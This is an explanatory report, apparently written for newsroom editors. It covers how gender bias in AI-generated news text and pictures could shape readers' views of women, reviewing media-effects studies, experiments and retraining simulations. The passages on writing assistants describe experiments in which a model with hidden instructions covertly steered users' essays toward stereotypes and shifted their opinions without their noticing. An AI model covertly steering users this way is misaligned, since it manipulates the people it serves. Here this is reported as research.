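A newsroom can check Purcell's suspicion with a version of the gender-swap test. An editor collects full-length photographs of 30 male and 30 female politicians, crops them all at the chest and has the tool extend each one back to full length. Two people then separately compare each result with the original photograph and record any change in body shape, clothing or bare skin. The editor compares the totals for men and women.

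Sixty pictures are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. Even if all 30 pictures of women come out well, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. So even when a tool passes the test, someone should compare every edited picture with its original before publication.

Pictures generated from a written prompt have no original to compare them with, so the editor needs another standard. The prompts should come from the newsroom's own stories and leave gender open, such as "a finance minister presenting the budget" or "a family after a flood". The two raters look at 50 pictures per prompt and record each person's apparent gender, rough age and activity. For ordinary jobs, the editor can compare gender and age with official employment figures. To check who is speaking and who is listening, the editor only needs to compare the women and men in the same set of pictures.

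Guilbeault and colleagues studied pictures that people had put online, many of them before image generators existed. The age gaps they found are a good reason to include age in the test, but an editor can't use them to predict how a particular generator will draw a finance minister.

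## Estimating the effect: what ordinary news does to views of women

An editor who finds that a model drops women from summaries, or makes them look younger in pictures, still has to judge how much this matters. Researchers have studied the effects of human-made news and television for far longer than those of AI-generated news, so an estimate should start with their results. Coverage could change views of women in at least three ways. Seeing the same pattern repeatedly could shift people's sense of what is normal. The wording of a story could change whom readers blame or credit. And where news about power features few women, readers may come to think women are less fit to lead, and some women may decide not to seek leadership roles.

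### Repeated exposure

The best-known account of slow change is cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed in the 1970s. It predicts that heavy viewers will see the real world as more like the world on television than light viewers do. If most experts on screen are men, for example, heavy viewers should be more likely to picture an expert as a man. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, most earlier studies looked at whether individual messages or genres changed attitudes, while cultivation researchers study the effects of television as a whole. They first studied violence and later added sex roles, politics and other subjects.

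*Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 separate samples, going back to the 1970s. The average correlation between watching television and holding the beliefs it promotes was 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in viewing therefore account for about 1% of the differences in belief (0.107² ≈ 0.011). If we split people into heavier- and lighter-viewing halves, about 53% of the heavier viewers and 47% of the lighter viewers would hold the television view more strongly than the typical person.

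The correlation has stayed much the same for decades, despite huge changes in television. As the theory predicts, it was stronger for total viewing than for particular genres, though the link with total viewing has weakened over time. The average covers all television and every subject that cultivation researchers study, rather than just news and gender, so it gives editors a rough guide to how large such effects tend to be.

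It also shows why a small reader survey is unlikely to give a clear answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.107, a publisher would need to survey about 680 people. With 200 people, it would miss the correlation about two-thirds of the time. One publisher supplies only part of what its readers see, so the effect of its own coverage would probably be even harder to detect.

A correlation also can't show which came first, since people with traditional views may watch more television. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues ran one with 423 people in the US. One group searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, and another searched Google News for written descriptions of them. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.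 After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

The people who searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. If we read the scale as a share of men, that is a difference of three percentage points, such as rating a job 63% male instead of 60%. The measure ignores direction, so it counts stronger associations with women as well as with men. The difference was much larger for some occupations. "Model" scored −0.32 among people who searched for text and −0.62 among those who searched for pictures.

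News text had no detectable effect. The text group's ratings differed from the control group's by only 0.001. One likely reason is that a written description of a doctor's work can leave out the doctor's gender, which a photograph almost always shows. But this result is weak evidence that news text is harmless, because the researchers could rule out only effects of 0.11 or more, nearly twice the effect they found for pictures. The participants were also looking for descriptions of jobs, and a story about a particular surgeon or minister may affect readers differently.

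Online images also exaggerate how male many jobs are. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations with US employment figures. They found that the Google images, collected in 2020, averaged 0.15 on the same scale (about 57% men), compared with 0.08 (about 54% men) for the real workforce.

The participants rated the occupations only once, straight after searching, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change in their stated beliefs lasted. They took an implicit association test twice, on the day of the search and three days later. The test measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed more bias than the control group on the first day, and it was the only group that still did three days later. However, the first day's difference between the picture and text groups was not statistically significant. Researchers disagree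 about how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only "suggestive".

### How grammar shifts blame

Linguists in the field of cognitive grammar argue that a sentence introduces an event through one of the people involved. "He killed her" starts with the killer, "she was killed" starts with the victim, and "the tragedy" mentions neither. The theory predicts that readers will hold a killer less responsible when the grammar leaves him out.

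Much of the evidence comes from Italian reports of violence against women. *Responsibility attribution in gender-based domestic violence* (Meluzzi, Valvason and colleagues, 2021) marked 720 phrases describing acts of violence in 40 articles from four local newspapers. The most common kinds of phrase put the perpetrator in the background or presented the violence as something that just happened. In January 2019, for example, *La Provincia Pavese* did not mention the attacker when it wrote "La drammatica aggressione è avvenuta lunedì pomeriggio" ("The dramatic aggression occurred on Monday afternoon").

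The researchers then wrote several versions of a news report, each describing the violence differently. They divided 274 readers into groups, gave each group one version, and asked four questions about the perpetrator and the victim. This is a good design because readers who see only one version can't compare the wordings and guess what the study is about. Readers assigned the perpetrator less responsibility when the report used passive verbs or nouns such as "the aggression". Meluzzi and colleagues are slightly more cautious in the abstract of the published article than in that of the preprint, writing that the perpetrator "could be assigned less responsibility".

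For *Dead or Murdered?* (2022), Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues recruited 240 people, mostly through Italian universities, to rate 400 real newspaper sentences about killings of women. Some participants judged, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much each sentence focused on the murderer, the victim or something else.

| Type of sentence | Focus on the murderer | Focus on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Active, as in "he murdered her" | 3.9 | 2.7 |
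| Passive, as in "she was killed" | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Noun for the killing, as in "the murder" | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Verb for the death, as in "she died" | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Noun for a disaster, as in "the tragedy" | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Changing the sentence from passive to active doubles the focus on the murderer, a very large difference on a five-point scale. But a sentence can focus on the killer and still partly excuse him, as the researchers point out with the example "Blinded by jealousy, he killed her." The participants were also judging what each sentence conveyed, not how guilty they thought the man was. The experiment by Meluzzi and colleagues comes closer to measuring readers' own judgment.

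Vocabulary matters as well as grammar. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) paired sentences about the same killing that placed different amounts of blame on the killer. One low-blame headline was "donna trovata morta in casa: si sospetta il compagno" ("woman found dead at home: her partner is suspected"). The high-blame sentence paired with it began "Donna massacrata in casa" ("Woman massacred at home") and reported that the man she lived with had been arrested for murder.

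Both headlines start with the woman, so the order of the people can't explain the difference. Unlike "found dead", "massacred" implies a killer. The second headline also mentions the arrest, which the first newspaper may not have known about. An editor can change "found dead" to "killed" once the police have established that someone killed her, but shouldn't make a headline more accusing than the evidence allows.

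### What coverage costs women who run for office

Wording can also change how much credit people get. According to role congruity theory, which the psychologists Alice Eagly and Steven Karau set out in 2002, people expect leaders to be tough and competitive and women to be warm and caring. A woman who leads therefore risks seeming either a poor leader or an unfeminine woman. The theory predicts that coverage of her family, looks or warmth will lower her standing as a leader by drawing attention to the mismatch.

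Women in politics do get more coverage of this kind. *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage* (Van der Pas and Aaldering, 2020) reviewed 90 studies covering more than 750,000 news stories. Journalists wrote more about women's looks and families than about men's, and mentioned women's gender more often. They also tended to rate men's chances of winning higher and to quote men directly more often, though most of that evidence comes from North America. The review found no clear gap in tone, as similar numbers of studies found more positive coverage of women, more positive coverage of men, and no difference.

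*Gender differences and similarities in news media effects on political candidate evaluations* (Rohrbach, Aaldering and Van der Pas, 2023) combined 50 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, to estimate how such coverage affects views of female politicians. Participants saw news coverage of a male or female politician and then rated that person. The table gives some of the results as Hedges' *g*, the gap between the ratings of women and men in standard deviations. A negative number means that women were rated lower. The last column compares how likely the data are with and without a gap, so "8 to 1 for" means that they are eight times as likely if there is a gap.

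| Coverage | What participants rated | Gap (*g*) | 95% range | Evidence for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative in tone | Voting preference | −1.01 | −1.77 to −0.43 | 8 to 1 for |
| Looks, described neutrally | Voting preference | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.26 | 2.5 to 1 for |
| Looks, described positively | Voting preference | −0.37 | −0.63 to −0.10 | 12.5 to 1 for |
| Children | Viability as a candidate | −0.44 | −0.96 to 0.07 | 2 to 1 for |
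| Caring or cooperative traits | Viability as a candidate | −0.24 | −0.33 to −0.14 | 167 to 1 for |
| "Masculine" issues, such as defence | Voting preference | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 | 11 to 1 against |
| Emotional behaviour | Voting preference | −0.02 | −0.35 to 0.32 | 6 to 1 against |
| Involvement in a scandal | Voting preference | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.34 | 50 to 1 for |
| Attacks on an opponent | Voting preference | 0.67 | 0.07 to 1.28 | 2 to 1 for |

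A gap of −0.24 is small. If we picked one rating of a woman and one of a man at random, the woman's would be higher about 43% of the time, instead of 50%. With a gap of −1.01, it would be higher only 24% of the time, but the range around −1.01 is so wide that the true gap could be less than half as large.

Most kinds of coverage affected women and men similarly. Rohrbach and colleagues found no gap for any kind of policy coverage, and voters punished women less than men for scandals and for attacking opponents. Coverage of a woman's caring side made her seem less electable but did not produce a gap in voting preference. The results only partly support role congruity theory, and they don't justify treating every difference in coverage as harmful.

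The result for positive descriptions of looks is the most useful one for an editor, because a compliment is easy to let through. Adding "a warm smile" to a story about a female candidate would improve its sentiment score, but in these experiments women did worse than men after coverage like this.

These gaps don't measure the effect of the coverage exactly, because each one compares women with men who received the same kind of coverage and so includes any gap that would have existed without it. That baseline gap is probably small, since Rohrbach and colleagues cite other experiments and election studies in which voters showed little overt bias against women. The experiments also can't reproduce everything that decides a real vote, such as years of loyalty to a party.

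### Absence and the decision to stand

If most of the leaders in the news are men, people may go on thinking of leadership as a man's job. Van der Pas and Aaldering argue that this could discourage young women from entering politics and parties from choosing them as candidates. Voters are also more likely to support politicians they have heard of, so women could lose votes directly if they get less coverage.

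The gap in coverage between male and female politicians varies by country. Across all the studies, the average woman received about 93 mentions for every 100 that the average man received, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In countries with proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes, she received about 71. There was almost no gap in countries such as the US and Canada, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. All the proportional systems studied were in Europe, so something else about European politics or journalism could be the cause.

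In *Political Leadership in the Media*, Aaldering and Van der Pas (2018) searched all Dutch national newspapers from September 2006 to September 2012 for descriptions of politicians' leadership qualities. Male politicians received more of this coverage than female politicians in ordinary periods, but not during election campaigns. An auditor who tests a news service only in the weeks before an election could therefore miss this gap.

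The evidence that such coverage puts women off politics is weaker. Haraldsson and Wängnerud (2019), in *The effect of media sexism on women’s political ambition*, compared countries using data from the Global Media Monitoring Project, the source of the 26% figure for women in the news. In countries with more sexist media, women made up a smaller share of parliamentary candidates. Haraldsson and Wängnerud suggest a "bystander effect", in which women who might have stood for office decide not to after seeing how the media portray other women.

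The relationship could also run the other way, because journalists have fewer female candidates to write about in countries where few women stand. A third factor, such as traditional attitudes, could affect both the news and how many women stand. A comparison of countries at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

A laboratory experiment gave a different result. Haraldsson (2022) ran a mock campaign and election in which some participants saw political news that under-reported women and portrayed both sexes in traditional ways. In certain conditions, this news seemed to make men less interested in a political career and women more interested, perhaps because the women wanted to challenge the unfairness. Women may react against a short burst of obvious discrimination but be discouraged by years of milder discrimination, though neither study tests that explanation. Editors have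 good reason to correct the absence of women from political news, but they can't yet say how many more women would stand for office as a result.

### Effects outside the laboratory

Laboratory effects may fade within hours, and outside the laboratory people choose what to read and watch. Studying real events can help with both problems. Cerqua, Letta and colleagues (2026), in *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women*, studied how Italians responded to killings of women that received exceptional attention. They used monthly figures going back to 2017 to estimate how many calls the national anti-violence helpline would have received if each killing had not happened, and compared this with the actual number.

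In the six months after the killing of Giulia Tramontano in May 2023, calls were 29% higher than predicted. After the killing of Giulia Cecchettin that November, they were 48% higher, and police reports of abuse against women were 23% higher. Calls were still above the predicted level at the end of 2024, though the two killings were too close together to separate their longer-term effects. Calls rose in the north, centre and south of the country, so the response wasn't limited to people living near the crimes.

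Cerqua and colleagues found no increase in killings of women after either case. This suggests that reports rose because victims and their friends and relatives had become more willing to seek help, rather than because violence had increased. It also doesn't support the worry that heavy coverage encourages other men to kill. However, such killings are rare enough that the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers don't claim that the attention prevented any.

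The researchers conclude that people respond when a case gets a great deal of attention and also resembles a danger they recognise from their own relationships. Saman Abbas, whose relatives killed her, received about as much coverage as Tramontano, but calls and police reports did not rise comparably. Nor was there a detectable rise after the killing of Alessandra Matteuzzi, an intimate-partner case like Tramontano's and Cecchettin's but less prominent. Few cases get as much attention as Tramontano's. Of 607 killings between 2019 and 2024, those of Cecchettin, Tramontano and Abbas accounted for 34% of the articles.

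The Italian study is strong evidence that public attention can change behaviour across a country for months. It doesn't isolate the effect of news, because huge demonstrations and many social media posts also followed Cecchettin's death. It measured the amount of attention, not the wording of the articles, so it isn't evidence that the effects of grammar last.

The Italian results are also less open to the objection that audiences choose their media, because a story that dominates every outlet is hard to avoid. Cerqua and colleagues cite a 2009 study of cable television in India by the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, which linked wider access to television with lower acceptance of domestic violence. Viewers have less control over when cable reaches their village than over which programmes they watch, so their existing views are less likely to explain the link. The change was in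 women's favour, which fits cultivation theory's prediction that people absorb whatever picture of women the programmes repeat, traditional or not.

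## Estimating the effect: experiments with AI-made text and pictures

Researchers have tested the influence of AI output more directly than that of television or newspapers. They have shown people biased pictures or text, or had them write with a biased assistant, and measured what changed. In most of these experiments the researchers chose the bias themselves, so the results show how people respond to biased output, whichever model made it. These results also go out of date more slowly than an audit of a particular model.

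### Pictures of financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes the test most similar to scrolling past a picture in the news. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the US, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

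A hundred people, including a control group, looked at sets of six faces (a White, an Asian and a Black person of each gender) and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. The control group then saw abstract patterns, while the others saw the generated pictures, three at a time, for a second and a half. Afterwards, everyone repeated the first task. The figures for women in the table are the sum of the results for White, Asian and Black women.

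| Choice of financial manager | Before the pictures | After the pictures | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Women of all three groups | 46.3% | 41.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |

Choices of White men rose by 5.8 percentage points after participants saw the pictures and fell by 1.1 in the control group, a difference of 7 points with a margin of error from 1 to 13. Choices of women fell by 4.7 points, but Glickman and Sharot compared White men with each other group separately and did not test women as a whole. Most of that drop was in choices of Asian women, which went from 20.2% to 17.1%, while choices of White women hardly changed. The pictures seem to have shifted ideas about race at least as much as ideas about gender.

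The participants made their second set of choices right after seeing the pictures, so the experiment didn't measure how long the shift lasted. The experiment also can't show that AI pictures do more harm than ordinary ones, because the control group saw abstract patterns. A set of real photographs in which 85% of the managers were White men might have had the same effect.

Glickman and Sharot compared AI with people in a simpler task. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified the groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

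New participants then gave their own answer for each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last round, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

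The network exaggerated the original bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing else predicts the answer, a program makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing the more common one. Language models set to a low temperature exaggerate majorities in a similar way.

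### Descriptions of strangers

Text can also change how people see a particular woman or man. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed 782 people photographs of strangers and asked them to choose the character traits that fitted their first impression. Other people had already rated each trait on a five-point scale from typically female to typically male. Each participant's bias was measured as the difference between the average score of the traits they chose for men and the average for women.

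Each participant judged 24 faces without advice and another 24 with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the advice was a pair of highlighted traits that the researchers had picked. In the other two, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the advice as a description of about 30 words based on three chosen traits. The advice fitted gender stereotypes for some participants and contradicted them for others.

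Participants in every group began with a small stereotyped bias. Stereotyped advice increased it, and advice that went against stereotypes reversed it. In the second experiment, the bias in participants' choices was 46% as large as the bias in the advice when the advice was stereotyped, and 29% as large when it went against stereotypes. For example, if the recommended traits for men and women were 2 points apart on the scale, stereotyped advice would have left participants' choices about 0.9 points apart.

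Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against stereotypes spreads less well. But the comparison favors stereotyped advice, because participants already leaned that way before they saw any. The gap also shrank to 51% versus 45%, and was not statistically significant, when GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions that mostly used the exact trait words. For women's faces, participants accepted typically male traits as readily as typically female ones.

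The third group in the GPT-3.5 experiments read neutral descriptions. These removed participants' bias when the model mostly kept to the trait words, but not when it could paraphrase them freely. An editor who asks a model for neutral wording shouldn't assume it will make readers' impressions neutral.

This experiment comes closest to reading a short news profile of an unfamiliar scientist. It probably overstates the effect of a profile, because participants had only a face and the advice to judge from. A news story usually also says what the scientist has done, which gives readers a better basis for judgment. The advice also stayed on screen while participants chose, so some may have matched words instead of forming an opinion.

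### Writing with a biased assistant

Reporters who draft with AI are exposed to its bias before their readers are. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment on how such exposure affects writers. In it, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The posts and opinions of those who used the assistant moved towards its side.

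*Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with two more experiments, which *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote an essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and others used a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without help.

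People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The views of the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion also moved. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect. A news reader is more like someone reading the list, so the half-point shift is a better guide to the possible effect on reporters than on their readers.

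The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4. The opinions of people who used it again moved towards its side, while the control group's did not. Neither experiment dealt with gender, and an assistant that argues for fracking states its position much more openly than one that tends to call women "supportive".

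In a June 2026 experiment on gender stereotypes, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues 2026, *Contaminated Collaboration*). The male and female graduates' biographies differed only in name and pronouns. One group of students wrote without AI. The other two groups used Llama 3.3 70B, which had hidden instructions to ignore gender in one group and to steer men and women towards stereotyped jobs in the other.

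A recommendation counted as stereotyped if the graduate's gender made up more than 60% of US workers in that job. The researchers also used Wan and Chang's classifier to count agentic sentences, which present someone as leading, deciding or achieving.

| Result | Biased assistant | No AI | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays recommending a stereotyped job | 71% | 45% | 39% |
| Agentic sentences in essays about men | 72% | 75% | 68% |
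| Agentic sentences in essays about women | 48% | 63% | 64% |

The biased assistant changed the essays about women far more than those about men. Among essays about women, 70% recommended a mostly female job when students used the biased assistant, compared with 15% when they used the neutral one. None of the students in either AI group reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

Having a person write the final text removed only some of the bias. The gap between men and women in agentic sentences was 34 points when the biased assistant wrote career plans on its own, and 24 points in the students' essays. A newsroom therefore can't assume that a reporter who writes the final draft will filter out a model's stereotypes.

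The difference between the 39% with the neutral assistant and the 45% without AI could easily be due to chance. The assistant tended to suggest jobs held mostly by men for everyone, and 60% of the essays about women recommended one. The measure counts these essays as free of stereotypes, even though an assistant that treats men's jobs as the default isn't neutral.

Hossain and colleagues measured what the students wrote, not what they believed. The students had to make at least three requests to the assistant and may have kept some of its wording. The instructions given to the assistant probably made it much more biased than the tools reporters ordinarily use. The experiment shows that people can repeat a model's stereotypes in their own writing, but it did not measure how often this happens in newsrooms.

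### Labels and warnings

The experiments give little reason to expect that labelling articles as AI-generated would protect readers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or right afterwards, and neither warning reduced the change in their opinions. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

The people who looked at the financial managers also knew that AI had made the pictures, and their choices still shifted. In the task with sad and happy faces, the AI label even seems to have strengthened the effect, since participants picked up less of the network's bias when Glickman and Sharot passed off its answers as another person's. Participants may have thought that a computer would be better at the task. People are less likely to think so about news, where only 20% trust chatbots.

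A Spanish-language experiment from November 2026 looked at labels and gender together. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content through Human Assessment*, asked 122 Spanish speakers how far they agreed with short statements about men and women. Half the statements came from Google's autocomplete and were biased, such as "El hombre reprime sus sentimientos" ("Men suppress their feelings"). People wrote the other half, which stated established facts, for example, that women tend to hold fewer positions of power.

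The researchers told participants in one condition that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones. The median rating of the biased statements was 3 out of 5 with or without this notice. The 58 people who answered under both conditions did not change their ratings by a statistically significant amount. With the notice, they spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the factual statements but no extra time on the biased ones.

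This is weak evidence about labels on news. The notice was vaguer than a label on an article, because participants couldn't tell which statements it referred to. Small changes may also not show up in ratings on a five-point scale. Eighty-nine participants were men and 32 were women, which matters because the statements were about the two sexes. Autocomplete suggestions partly reflect what people search for, so they aren't typical of what a language model writes.

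In Serrano and colleagues' study, participants agreed less with the biased statements than with the factual ones even when nobody had mentioned AI, so they were already judging the content. This result doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that people may examine AI content less carefully than human content.

More specific information can lower people's trust in AI. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to make many pictures for each of 40 social roles, then merged each role's pictures into one average face. Software classified only six of the 40 faces as women, including the nurse and the receptionist. Trust in AI output fell by about 0.6 standard deviations among 291 people in the US after they saw either these portraits or a table of the same findings. The experiment did not test whether they would then resist the influence of biased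 pictures, and the writing-assistant experiments suggest that knowing about a bias isn't enough to resist it.

None of these experiments tested labels on news articles, so they don't show how labels would affect trust in a newspaper. A label also can't do much about under-representation, because readers still won't know whom a summary left out.

### The missing link to news

None of the experiments described above showed people AI-written news and then measured their views of women. An editor can fill part of this gap with studies of ordinary news. Newspapers seldom disclose their use of AI, and readers who don't know whether a journalist or a model wrote a sentence should react to it the same way in either case. If a journalist's coverage of a female candidate's looks reduces support for her, the same words from a model should reduce it by about as much.

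That argument applies to single sentences, but not to the effect of reading AI news for months. A direct test would randomly assign readers to human-written articles or AI versions of the same stories. Half of each group would learn from a label whether a person or AI wrote the text. At least a week after the last article, the researchers would ask readers, for example, what share of scientists are women or how competent a particular minister seems.

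Such a test would need many participants. The pictures of financial managers shifted choices by 0.46 standard deviations, and an experiment with about 75 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Ordinary AI articles probably differ much less from human ones than those pictures differed from reality, so their effect is probably smaller. For the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

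### Adding up exposure

Without a direct test, an editor can at least estimate how much AI changes what readers see. The change in women's overall share of the people in the news is the proportion of articles that involve AI, multiplied by the difference in women's share in those articles. Russell and colleagues' audit of US newspapers found some AI text in 9.1% of articles. Suppose women's share is two percentage points lower in those articles:

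*change in overall share* = 0.091 × (−2 points) ≈ −0.18 points

A reader would therefore see one fewer woman for every 550 people in the news, a loss of 0.18 percentage points. Women's share of the people in print and broadcast news rose from 17% to 26% between 1995 and 2025, or 0.3 points a year, so this loss would undo about seven months of progress. If AI were involved in every article, the loss would be 2 points, or nearly seven years of progress.

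Those times depend on which rate of progress the editor uses. News websites are the closest match because all the articles in the audit were online.

| Pace of progress | Points a year | Time lost if 9.1% of articles involve AI | Time lost if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print and broadcast, 1995–2025 | 0.30 | 7 months | 6.7 years |
| Print and broadcast, 2010–2025 | 0.13 | 16 months | 15 years |
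| News websites, 2015–2025 | 0.40 | 5 months | 5 years |

The two-point difference is an assumption. It is about the size of the drop in female pronouns that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found with early LLaMA models, although they counted pronouns rather than people. In the headline test by Fang and colleagues, the estimated drop in female words was 0.4 points for ChatGPT, too small to distinguish from zero, and 7.3 points for Grover. With those figures, the same sum gives a loss of about six weeks for ChatGPT and just over two years for Grover. If a model includes more women than journalists do, the sum gives a gain.

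Exposure is also uneven. The newspaper audit counted articles, not readers, and large newspapers used AI much less than small ones, so the typical reader's exposure may be below 9.1%. But among articles in languages other than English, the share was 31%. Readers of those articles would lose 0.62 points, or about two years of progress at the long-term pace. Someone who gets half their news from a chatbot with the same two-point tilt would lose one point.

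The calculation covers only under-representation, not stereotyped portrayal. But nearly all the effects in the experiments came from how pictures and text portrayed people, and none of the experiments could have detected a change as small as one missing woman in 550. At the level of AI use in the 2025 audit, an editor with limited time should worry more about portrayals and pictures than about a small average drop in how many women are named.

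### Many outlets, few models

The calculation also assumes that different newspapers' errors are independent. Suppose ten newspapers each get women's share wrong by about 5 points, some too high and some too low. Most of these errors cancel out for a reader who follows all ten, so the average across the newspapers is typically off by about 1.6 points (5 ÷ √10). But if all ten use the same model, and it puts women's share 5 points too low, the average is still off by 5 points.

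People may also absorb a consistent bias more easily. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learned the network's bias partly because its answers had less random variation than other people's. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it.

Using several models might not solve the problem if they lean the same way. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones. The models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias, unlike the base models. The study did not cover gender, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

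News models seem less likely to share a bias in how often they mention women, since most of the models in the headline test showed no clear bias in either direction. They are more likely to share stereotypes. For example, ten models gave women the leading role in stories about many of the same jobs. But a shared fault is also easier to correct, because one change by the developer reaches every newspaper that uses the model.

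### When generated news becomes training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which now includes articles that earlier models wrote. If each model mentions slightly fewer women than its training text does, and the next model learns from its output, women could appear less and less often. Researchers have tested this by training models repeatedly on generated text, though the studies below look at either news or gender, not both.

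*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 1,518 US political news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model then wrote 1,518 articles, which were used to train the next model, and so on for ten rounds. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles right-leaning, although only a third of the articles used to train that model came from right-leaning outlets. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

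The wording also changed. In one article about immigration, "undocumented immigrant" became "illegal immigrants" from the first model onwards. By the tenth round the text was largely incoherent, which a publisher would have noticed, but the slant had grown well before then.

The experiment's setup favours amplification. Wang and colleagues trained each model only on the previous model's text. They also had the models choose the most likely word every time, which exaggerates any majority pattern even without retraining.

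The main evidence on gender comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin's *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026). They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose each person's job from two related ones, such as nurse and physician. The bias score measured how much the model's accuracy differed between women and men in the same profession.

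In the version that the researchers emphasise, the model completed the openings of real biographies, and each round of training built on the last. Its bias score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. In the first round it rose to 15.8 while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, which supports the claim that bias can grow before other faults appear. But by the fifth round, the general knowledge score had dropped from 42% to 32%.

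The other results are less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the bias score reached 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. On a separate test of whether the model preferred stereotyped sentences, the version with the rising bias score improved slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. Proskurina and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, some of which jump by several points between rounds. The study shows that repeated training can strengthen gender stereotypes in a small model, but not that it always does.

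Broader evidence suggests that most traits don't get stronger when passed from one model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or a low opinion of humanity, and trained new models on their output. The trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of the 270 trials that used generated documents. It usually stayed the same or faded, and when it did get stronger, the text tended to become less coherent.

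The researchers added all seven traits on purpose, and none was a gender stereotype. A stereotype that is already common in human writing may behave differently, because the human text used to train each new model also contains it. A trait that merely persists is also a problem, since a bias in this year's articles could reappear in later models.

Roe and colleagues found one method that reliably strengthened a model's traits. They repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented the traits from growing stronger. A publisher that keeps adjusting one model to favour its own recent articles would take a similar risk.

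Human-written news should also limit the build-up. Suppose women's share in human-written news stays constant, and each new model writes articles in which women's share is *d* points lower than in the news it learned from. If a proportion *f* of that news is AI-generated, the gap between AI and human-written news eventually settles at:

*long-run gap* = *d* ÷ (1 − *f*)

With a loss of 2 points each time, the gap depends heavily on how much of the training news is AI-generated.

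| AI-generated share of the training news | Long-run gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points |
| 9.1% | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 4 points |
| 90% | 20 points |

At 9.1%, retraining adds only 0.2 points to the gap and raises the loss in a reader's overall share from 0.18 to 0.20 points. Wang and colleagues trained each new model entirely on generated text, a case where this formula gives no limit. Their experiments show what could go wrong if very little human writing were left on the web, but they are a poor forecast while people still write most of the news.

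The formula assumes that journalists' own writing doesn't change, but the experiment in which students wrote with a biased assistant gives reason to doubt that. If reporters pick up a model's bias, the human-written articles in the next training set will include fewer women too, and the gap between AI and human news will understate the loss.

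## Correcting drafts and monitoring what is published

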